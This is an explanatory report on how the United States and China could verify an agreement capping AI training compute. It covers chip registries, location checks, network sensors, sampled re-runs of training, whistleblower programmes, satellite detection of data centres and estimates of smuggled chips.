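Scher and Thiergart reviewed published research and talked to experts about how the United States and China could check an agreement between them. They assume the cheater would be one of the world's most capable states, with the chips in its own buildings and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on fooling inspectors. They want to make cheating far harder, though they don't expect to make it impossible. For example, a forbidden training run might take more than 100 times as long, so a run that now takes 100 days would take more than 27 years.

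In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews. They looked for ways to defeat each tool, and then for a defence. They assume that a government could make its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and AI developers all work together against the inspectors. Computer security normally relies on trusting at least one of these groups, and several experts said the problem differed from the ones they usually work on.

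In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that methods improve fast, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They reason that a system that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones.

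Planning for the worst can delay verification, because a design that has to defeat every conceivable trick may not be ready when governments want it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws the lesson from nuclear weapons that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Worst-case planning makes more sense for equipment that would stay in place for a decade than for the first year of a pause.

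The RAND design is also limited to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. At the rate used earlier, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Baker and colleagues warn that checks based on samples and estimates may not distinguish small violations from noise, so a ceiling as low as MIRI's would need more precise checks.

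### Matching tools to claims

A developer could lie about its declared work, declare work that breaks the rules and hope inspectors don't notice, run undeclared work in a known data centre, or use chips that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues reason that if inspectors can rule out all four, no large violation remains.

A sensible cheat will choose whichever of those four kinds of cheating inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch them 95, 90, 85 and 30 percent of the time, the cheat's chance of being caught is 30 percent, and better tests of declared models would not raise it. For a US-China treaty, the weak point is probably hidden chips, because nobody has kept good track of the chips already sold.

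Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle deal with all four kinds of cheating. One consists of security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying.

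Features built into the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are computing, but rivals would have trouble trusting these features. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of them in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, and the world now has about 20 million H100-equivalents. Separate devices can be simpler, and inspectors could add some of them to existing chips. But inferring what a chip is doing from outside leaves a margin of error.

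*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and European authors, groups the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. The table shows one way to match the tools to these categories and to the claims a treaty would have to check.

| Claim | Tool | Approach | When it could start | How a cheat might defeat it |
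|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Chip registry, compared with factory and sales records | Oversight | Within a year | Using chips that already have false papers |
| Where they are | Counts by inspectors, then cameras | Oversight | Now | Hiding chips before the first count |
| Where they are | Signed location reports from the chips | Infrastructure | In two years or more | Stealing a chip's signing key |
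| What they are running | Re-running a sample of declared work | Proof | After years of development | Writing code designed to fool the re-run |
| What they are running | Network taps and power sensors | Infrastructure | After years of development | Keeping secret work within the margin of error |
| How capable and safe the model is | Tests on secure hardware | Proof | Now, on a small scale | Presenting a different model |
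| All of these | Whistleblowers and interviews | Oversight | Now | Using a few loyal people |

Most of the tools that could be used soon require people with access to buildings, records or staff. Scher and Thiergart's main argument in their report is that more access can often make up for missing technology.

### One training run, from registration to dispute

Suppose a treaty limits training to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company plans to use 20,000 H100s for 60 days. That comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run is legal.

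The company first enters each chip in a registry with its owner and location. Inspectors compare the entries with factory and sales records, then visit to look for a random sample of the chips. If 2 percent of the 20,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked 150 would find at least one of the missing chips about 95 percent of the time. Cameras show whether anyone moves chips between visits.

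Later, the chips might report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up without copying the chip's secret key to a machine closer to the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive. It also proposes video walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera. These are more familiar but show the auditor much more.

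Next, the company declares the site and the run. Inspectors compare the floor plan with the building, ideally during construction, to look for hidden rooms and unmetered power cables. The company also describes the model, the code and the data, though these stay encrypted or on machines that both sides guard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight, but it gives inspectors specific claims to test.

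During the run, taps and sensors collect readings that inspectors compare with the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would place the monitoring at the connection between the data centre and the outside world, instead of at each chip or server. For a data centre declared to run only finished models, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips, so that groups of, say, 128 could communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. The slow connections would be enough for sending text to users but not for training a large model across groups.

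The 60-day run uses 28.8 million chip-hours. If the readings leave 5 percent of them unexplained, the company could have done 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret work. That is a small fraction of this treaty's limit but twice MIRI's limit. Even under the higher limit, 25 such sites could together hide a forbidden run using only 500,000 chips, about a quarter of China's estimated stock. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained work across the country.

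The company also saves a copy of the model at, say, 1,000 points in the run. Afterwards, the inspectors choose 30 of the intervals between copies at random and repeat the training in each to see whether they get roughly the same result. They would do this in a trusted cluster, a small data centre where the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers while the inspected side guards the exits and controls what information leaves. With 1,000 H100s, the work would take 36 days. If the company had falsified 100 of the intervals, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, but if it had falsified only ten, the chance would be 26 percent. Repeating the training can only expose lies about declared work, so inspectors still need the taps and sensors to find undeclared work.

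Inspectors then return to check the seals and camera records and to take some of the sensors apart for signs of tampering. The company may take others apart to make sure the sensors aren't spying on it. The inspectors also compare a digital fingerprint of the finished model's weights with fingerprints of the last saved copy and of the model that customers use, and then test the finished model. Only a short result, perhaps "pass" or "fail", needs to leave the trusted cluster.

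A dispute might begin when the sensors record 8 percent more energy use than the declared work should need. The company may be hiding something, or it may be running other chips in the building inefficiently so that they answer users faster. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive access to the part of the site in question. If doubts remained, the inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. Baker and colleagues would also expect the host government to report any violation it found. If it stayed silent about a violation it should have noticed, the other side could treat it as an accomplice. Each stage would need a deadline, or a cheat could use the procedure to gain time.

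### Why six layers may be worth little more than three

Several imperfect tools can make a good system, but only if they fail for different reasons. If three tools each miss a violation 40 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, of the time. With six such tools, all six would miss it 0.4 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a single flaw defeats every layer for 20 percent of violations, and that each layer independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each layer still misses 40 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). But all three together now miss 21 percent, and six miss 20 percent, so doubling the number of layers barely helps.

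Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but some seem less independent than that. Taps and sensors are both installed in declared buildings, so neither would detect a secret one. They may also send their readings to the same trusted cluster for analysis. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying all work less well against a small group of loyal people. Combining different kinds of layer should therefore help more than adding another of the same kind. For example, tampering with a sensor requires engineers, and one of them might reveal the tampering.

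More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent layers raised a false alarm in 1 percent of months, an honest country would have a slightly more than even chance of being falsely accused at least once within a year. Requiring two layers to raise an alarm in the same month before an accusation is made would cut that chance to under 2 percent, but inspectors would miss more real violations.

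### Whistleblowers, interviews and resident inspectors

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for the first Gemini models. If each of 300 people who knew about a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, inspectors would hear of it 95 percent of the time. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent, and a government would pick people it trusted. The number of witnesses could also shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

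Baker and colleagues would have the treaty require companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors secure. A secure website or telephone line would not protect these witnesses well, because a government may be watching their screens. Every visitor would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had reported a violation. An employee could read the company's declarations about their own work on a computer whose screen neither side's minders could see, and then say whether they were true. Even an employee who did not know about the violation might notice that a declared project had never existed.

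The programme could offer money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports. Inspectors could limit false claims by paying only for reports they had confirmed independently. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering asylum, though that might not be enough for someone whose family stayed behind. Without explicit protection in the treaty, either country might prosecute a person who told its main rival about a secret programme. The two governments would have to agree on what employees may disclose and pass laws to protect those who disclose it.

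Interviews can also expose people who are trying to hide something, since a group has to keep its false stories consistent. Limiting interviewers to agreed questions would reduce how much they learned about other secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Resident inspectors, who stay at a site instead of visiting, can count chips, guard seals and watch for new equipment. But without special tools, someone standing beside a computer learns "essentially nothing" about what it is computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Embedded evaluators could learn some of this by reading a company's plans and questioning its staff.

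Inspectors could learn more by designing new tests as they went, but each intermediate result might reveal a secret. One remedy would be to isolate volunteer inspectors, but few people would accept that for long. Baker and colleagues also consider using AI agents as auditors, since the operators could wipe the agents' memories afterwards. The two governments would then have to agree on an AI system that both trusted.

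### How many years of preparation?

Scher and Thiergart think that countries could verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to very soon. Harack and colleagues say that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably be enough. They differ mainly in what the inspected country has to give up. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors into buildings, with cameras and perhaps temporary access to code. Harack and colleagues want a system that a military could accept even for its most secret work, which would require special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked.

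Even on Scher and Thiergart's estimates, better technology would take two to three years, with one to two years to develop a secure processor that could sit beside existing chips and another year to make and install it. A programme that started now would finish between late 2028 and late 2029. Engineers would also need to find the existing chips before they could fit the processors to them.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a design meant to be ready sooner. It would control how information moves in and out of existing data centres, so it would not need a chip that both sides trust. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no prototype that meets the standards its author considers necessary, so it is still unclear whether governments could install effective checks quickly.

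Existing hardware can support some verification. Recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used features of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The Oxford initiative thinks this is good enough for less sensitive work on a limited scale. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break it, so it might be enough for a company that wants to prove its honesty, but not if a government is trying to cheat.

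The form of the ceiling also affects how long preparation would take. If the ceiling were a halt, with chips switched off in guarded buildings, inspectors would mostly have to count and watch the chips, and they could start now. A limit on training compute would let the same chips keep serving customers, so it would require the harder checks on what the chips were running. To reach an agreement quickly, the two governments would have to either stop more AI work than necessary or show each other more than they would like.

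Estimates in years also depend on how much effort goes into the work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant devices that could sit beside AI chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million the next year for a wider range of hardware tools. Scher and Thiergart think a cheat might spend billions. With grants at that level, five years of ordinary work would not equal the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues have in mind.

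Governments could practise using verification tools before there is a treaty. The chip-export study notes that enforcing existing controls would test location checks that an AI agreement could use later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also proposes starting with domestic regulation, because verifying a treaty among many countries needs the most demanding tools. But enforcing export controls with a tool is a poor way to win China's confidence in it, since the controls are meant to keep chips out of China.

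### What Chinese scholars say

Several Chinese scholars, including Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, want the two countries to cooperate on verification before they trust each other. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) recommends tests that third parties can repeat, records that nobody can secretly alter, and cryptography that can prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Because models change quickly and may behave differently under test, Dong wants checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

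Dong also objects to how American institutions define safety. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy that protect American companies and justify export controls. A ceiling that rose only when developers produced an accepted safety case would face this objection unless Chinese experts helped decide what counted as one.

Dong's colleague Xiao Qian wrote in *Foreign Policy* before the September summit that official dialogue could not end the rivalry but could help the two sides manage shared risks and build technical confidence. Researchers have already begun talking. In March, people from the Safe AI Forum, which published Shih and colleagues' paper, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how each country regulates frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for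 U.S.–China Cooperation*. Shih and colleagues call for more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

These scholars don't speak for their government. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". A government could reject a slowdown and still fund verification research, because the research wouldn't commit it to anything. But none of these statements shows that Beijing would admit inspectors.

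Joint design would require both sides to be open about how the tools work. Engineers can trust a sensor more if they have seen its plans, but those plans may also show them how to fool it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could guide evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others secret, so that a cheater could never be sure which checks it faced.

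The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use the new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and Panda proposes an exchange between experts from both sides. The experts could begin with something small, such as a power sensor that both countries take apart, attack and try to improve. Each side would learn how far it could trust the device without having to reveal a model or the location of a data centre.

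## Finding chips and data centres from outside

Hidden chips are probably the weakest point in these verification designs. Either government can start looking for them without the other's consent by photographing buildings from space and tracing chips through factory, customs and court records. On present evidence, a country would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place but could hide a few thousand quite easily. Outside estimates of how many chips China has could be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

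### What satellite images show

Epoch AI keeps a public record of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the power supply, and then the number of chips.

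Epoch AI has used images to follow Huawei's Horinger site from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Analysts inferred this from coloured smears that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite images, and a later picture seemed to show water vapour above the cooling towers. By August 2026 three buildings were running. Horinger was never a secret, though, since an official ceremony marked the start of work.

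The power estimates have been fairly accurate. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its figures were almost exactly right, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit the reference data. Further analysis suggests that an estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that range would be about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, even if Epoch AI is right about which chips are inside. Larger errors are possible. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

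These checks concern sites that Epoch AI had already found, mainly through company announcements, news reports and social media. On 3 December 2026, its record covered an estimated 46 percent (range 30 to 79 percent) of the world's AI computing capacity. An intelligence agency would have better images and more analysts, but it would also be looking for unannounced sites.

Satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding a data centre from scratch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's discovery of an Amazon site in Mississippi fits that view. Analysts first read that Amazon had data centres in a certain county, then searched that county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

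Images are more useful for checking what a developer says about a known site. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permission for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after the public complained. A treaty inspector could catch a false declaration in a similar way, although China could refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over its territory.

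### How small a site could stay hidden

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like what any large building might have.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
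| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units outside a 12-metre container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find.

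A national search would also produce many false leads. Suppose China had 100,000 buildings of a suitable size, ten of which hid data centres, and the program found all ten but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Analysts would then need other evidence or a visit to eliminate each of about 1,000 false leads.

The detection limit also applies to power and heat, so the amount of computing that fits below it depends on how efficient the chips are. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 10 megawatts would supply only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If that holds for training, 10 megawatts could supply more than 50,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore be easier to hide than Huawei's, and each new generation easier to hide than the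 last.

Electricity records offer another way to search, because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of them using hundreds of megawatts. China would also have to share its utilities' records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

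#### Deliberate concealment

These limits are for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Even an ordinary commercial data centre can be large without looking it. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI, however, expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

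A government might also build data centres underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model underwater, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is maintenance, since large training runs need many hands-on repairs. Heat would reveal a working site only in very shallow or calm water, so the paper suggests listening for sites with underwater microphones and small robotic submarines. A disused mine looks like a better hiding place because technicians could reach the chips, the site could generate its own power, and the digging could pass for mining.

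Suppliers and researchers leave traces as well. A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of eight plans proposed watching where researchers work. This kind of monitoring has worked before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. A stop in publishing would be a weaker clue in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

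### Counting chips

New chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. TSMC dominates production of advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, so inspectors at a handful of plants could track each new chip from production to installation.

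Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

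#### The smuggling estimates

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, based on two calculations. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, which gives a central figure of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each sells, and gives about 700,000.

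The agreement between the two calculations is somewhat reassuring, but they share some evidence and each has a very wide range. Epoch AI's assumption about undetected smuggling is also close to a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The largest cases show that chip accounting can fail even when the manufacturer checks. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, and nobody has proved that they went to China. Epoch AI found a similar gap in trade statistics for 2024–25, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

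Individual documents reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million in total, or less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS thinks those data are probably unreliable.

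ChinaTalk has estimated China's total AI computing power in two ways. Counting chips gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and working out how much computing China's AI companies need gave about 2.8 million. The second estimate is only a rough check on the first because, as its author admits, it involves a good deal of guesswork. The 2.7 million also includes Western cloud computing that Chinese companies rent, which may partly explain why it is higher than the roughly two million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report.

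#### China's own production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, so Epoch AI estimated production partly by adding up the memory Huawei could obtain. It attributes 430,000 of the 2026 chips to memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 240,000 to Chinese-made memory and 80,000 to newly smuggled memory. The total matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

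This method depends on the memory being scarce, but the other 750,000 chips use a slower kind that China makes in quantity. Epoch AI had to rely on a press report of Huawei's plans for those chips. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. A range that wide would put Huawei's 2026 output between about 590,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

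Counting chips will get harder as China relies less on foreign ones. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic designs will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market this year. Customs records don't cover chips that never cross a border, and TSMC's records will cover fewer of China's chips as production moves to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC cannot yet match TSMC's most advanced processes, but it can make enough chips to matter to a treaty. A reliable count would require access to the records of SMIC and of CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

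### Chips that report their own location

Location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to send a signed reply to a trusted server, could keep a count of chips accurate after they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart consider the method's imprecision an advantage, since it may reveal only a chip's general location and doesn't require inspectors to enter a building.

American interest in these location checks comes mainly from export enforcement. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require them on advanced chips sold abroad. That December, Nvidia said it had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Installing it is optional, so it helps honest owners prove where their chips are but does little to expose smugglers. If every chip had to report its location, inspectors would at least have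 a reason to investigate any that didn't.

China has been suspicious of location tracking for chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for such tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A treaty could not rely on a system run by an American company, and it would need an equivalent for Huawei's chips, which Nvidia's software does not cover.

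### How many chips could be missing?

Take China's stock as two million H100-equivalents and suppose that the official count misses 5 percent of them, or 100,000. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The missing chips could therefore complete a training run of

100,000 × 1.26 × 10²² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, would roughly double that.

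An error of only 5 percent is an optimistic assumption today. If Washington accepted a total based on Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate, but the true number was at the top of its range, the count would miss 940,000 chips. Those chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Megaspeed's missing chips could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

The same arithmetic shows how accurate a count would need to be to enforce a given limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that ban training above a stated level: MIRI's at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

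| Ban on training above | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of a stock of two million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 4% |

No count of two million chips will be accurate to within 80, or even 800, so a ban at either of the lower levels would rely heavily on whistleblowers, spies and limits on research. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP is much more realistic, because the count would only have to be accurate to about 4 percent, and a single site with 80,000 chips would be well above the size at which satellites usually find a data centre. A cheat could divide the chips among nine sites of fewer than 10,000 each, but they would run somewhat slower, and all nine sites would have to be kept secret.

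These figures assume that the government controls every missing chip and can make them work together. Many smuggled chips are scattered among private buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 at a time, and collecting them would create witnesses. But a fixed percentage error hides more chips as the stock grows. If China's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did, a 5 percent error would hide 260,000 chips after one year and about 680,000 after two.

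### How long could a secret project last?

Published estimates of detection time are scarce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that finding the large ones could take "days or weeks". Both estimates apply to the start of an agreement, when inspectors need to find existing data centres and start monitoring them. Most of those would be ordinary commercial sites whose owners had no reason to hide them. Scher and colleagues treat ruling out a secret project with undeclared chips as a separate and significant challenge.

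Construction gives an outside observer more time to find a secret data centre. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that large American data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from groundbreaking to operation. If a secret site took 20 months to build, as Horinger's first building did, and was then used to train a model for a year, it would have to stay hidden for 32 months. If a government instead installed its chips in an existing factory within two months, it would have to hide the site for only 14 months.

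If intelligence agencies had a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, they would find the new building before training finished about 81 percent of the time, but the converted factory only 51 percent of the time. The 5 percent is invented, and the monthly chance might be much lower for a well-hidden site. The difference still suggests that negotiators should worry most about buildings and chips that exist before the treaty is signed. Satellite archives could help, because analysts could check old images of a suspicious building to see what equipment had arrived.

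### What a known data centre is computing

Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what their chips were doing. Harack and colleagues think states can learn about a rival's activity from outside in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but not reliably the details of its computing.

An observer often can't tell whose work a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. A banned training run could therefore take place in a well-known commercial data centre without anything looking unusual from above.

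A complete shutdown would be easier to check than a partial limit. If a treaty required a data centre to switch off its chips, moving fans or fresh vapour above the cooling towers would be good grounds for an inspection. Under a treaty that allowed some computing, the same signs would show only that the building was in use.

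## Engineering trials: checking what a data centre is computing

Inspectors need equipment inside a busy data centre to find out what it is computing. Engineers have started to build and test that equipment. Some of it detects hidden training very reliably, but most measurements cover one chip at a time, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Re-running a sample of the work

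The idea of policing training rules by repeating parts of a run comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model. The protocol has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone with the data can compute it, but nobody can recover the data from it or find other data that gives the same hash.
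2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run: the settings, the data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the chips, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to it. Inspectors then re-run a few of the segments between saved copies on a trusted cluster.

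The segment passes if the distance ‖W − W′‖ between the weights in the saved copy, W, and the weights the re-run produces, W′, is below an agreed tolerance. The hashes tie the transcript to work that took place on those chips. Without them, a developer could submit a valid transcript of a harmless run and conceal a forbidden one.

Inspectors need surprisingly few checks. If a developer has falsified a fraction f of the segments, n random checks will include at least one false segment with probability

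1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of segments are falsified, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one of them. The same 300 checks work about as well for a log of three million segments as for one of 30,000. Smaller frauds take more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding false records that make up 0.1 percent of the total.

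How small a fraud inspectors must be able to detect depends on the ceiling. At the rate used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so falsifying 1 percent of its records could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to detect falsification of about 0.08 percent of the records, which takes nearly 3,800 checks.

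These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment and never fails an honest one. If half the false segments passed, 300 checks would detect fraud in 1 percent of segments only 78 percent of the time. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed by chance, an honest developer would have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks, so inspectors would have to repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

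Nobody has shown that a re-run will always expose a fake transcript. Shavit adapted the segment check from a 2021 method for proving who trained a model, and researchers have since found ways to fool that method. A treaty makes the problem harder, because a government could work from the real transcript and might use more computing power on the fake than the original run took. One remedy is to make developers record a hash of their settings and data before training starts, but Shavit could not see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023, so this limitation matters more.

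### Why honest runs don't match exactly

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and if it then adds another 4, it gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at the time.

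*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different outputs. An inspector who required outputs to match exactly would accuse honest companies.

DiFR allows for these differences when checking a finished model's answers. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an inspector with the same seed can regenerate them and calculate the totals independently. DiFR measures how far the total for the company's token falls below the highest total the inspector calculated. If the inspector's totals are 8.31 for "cat" and 8.30 for "dog", a company that produced "dog" probably just rounded differently.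 If it produced "tree", with a total of 5.20, rounding would not explain the gap. A single token is weak evidence, so the inspector averages the gaps over many tokens.

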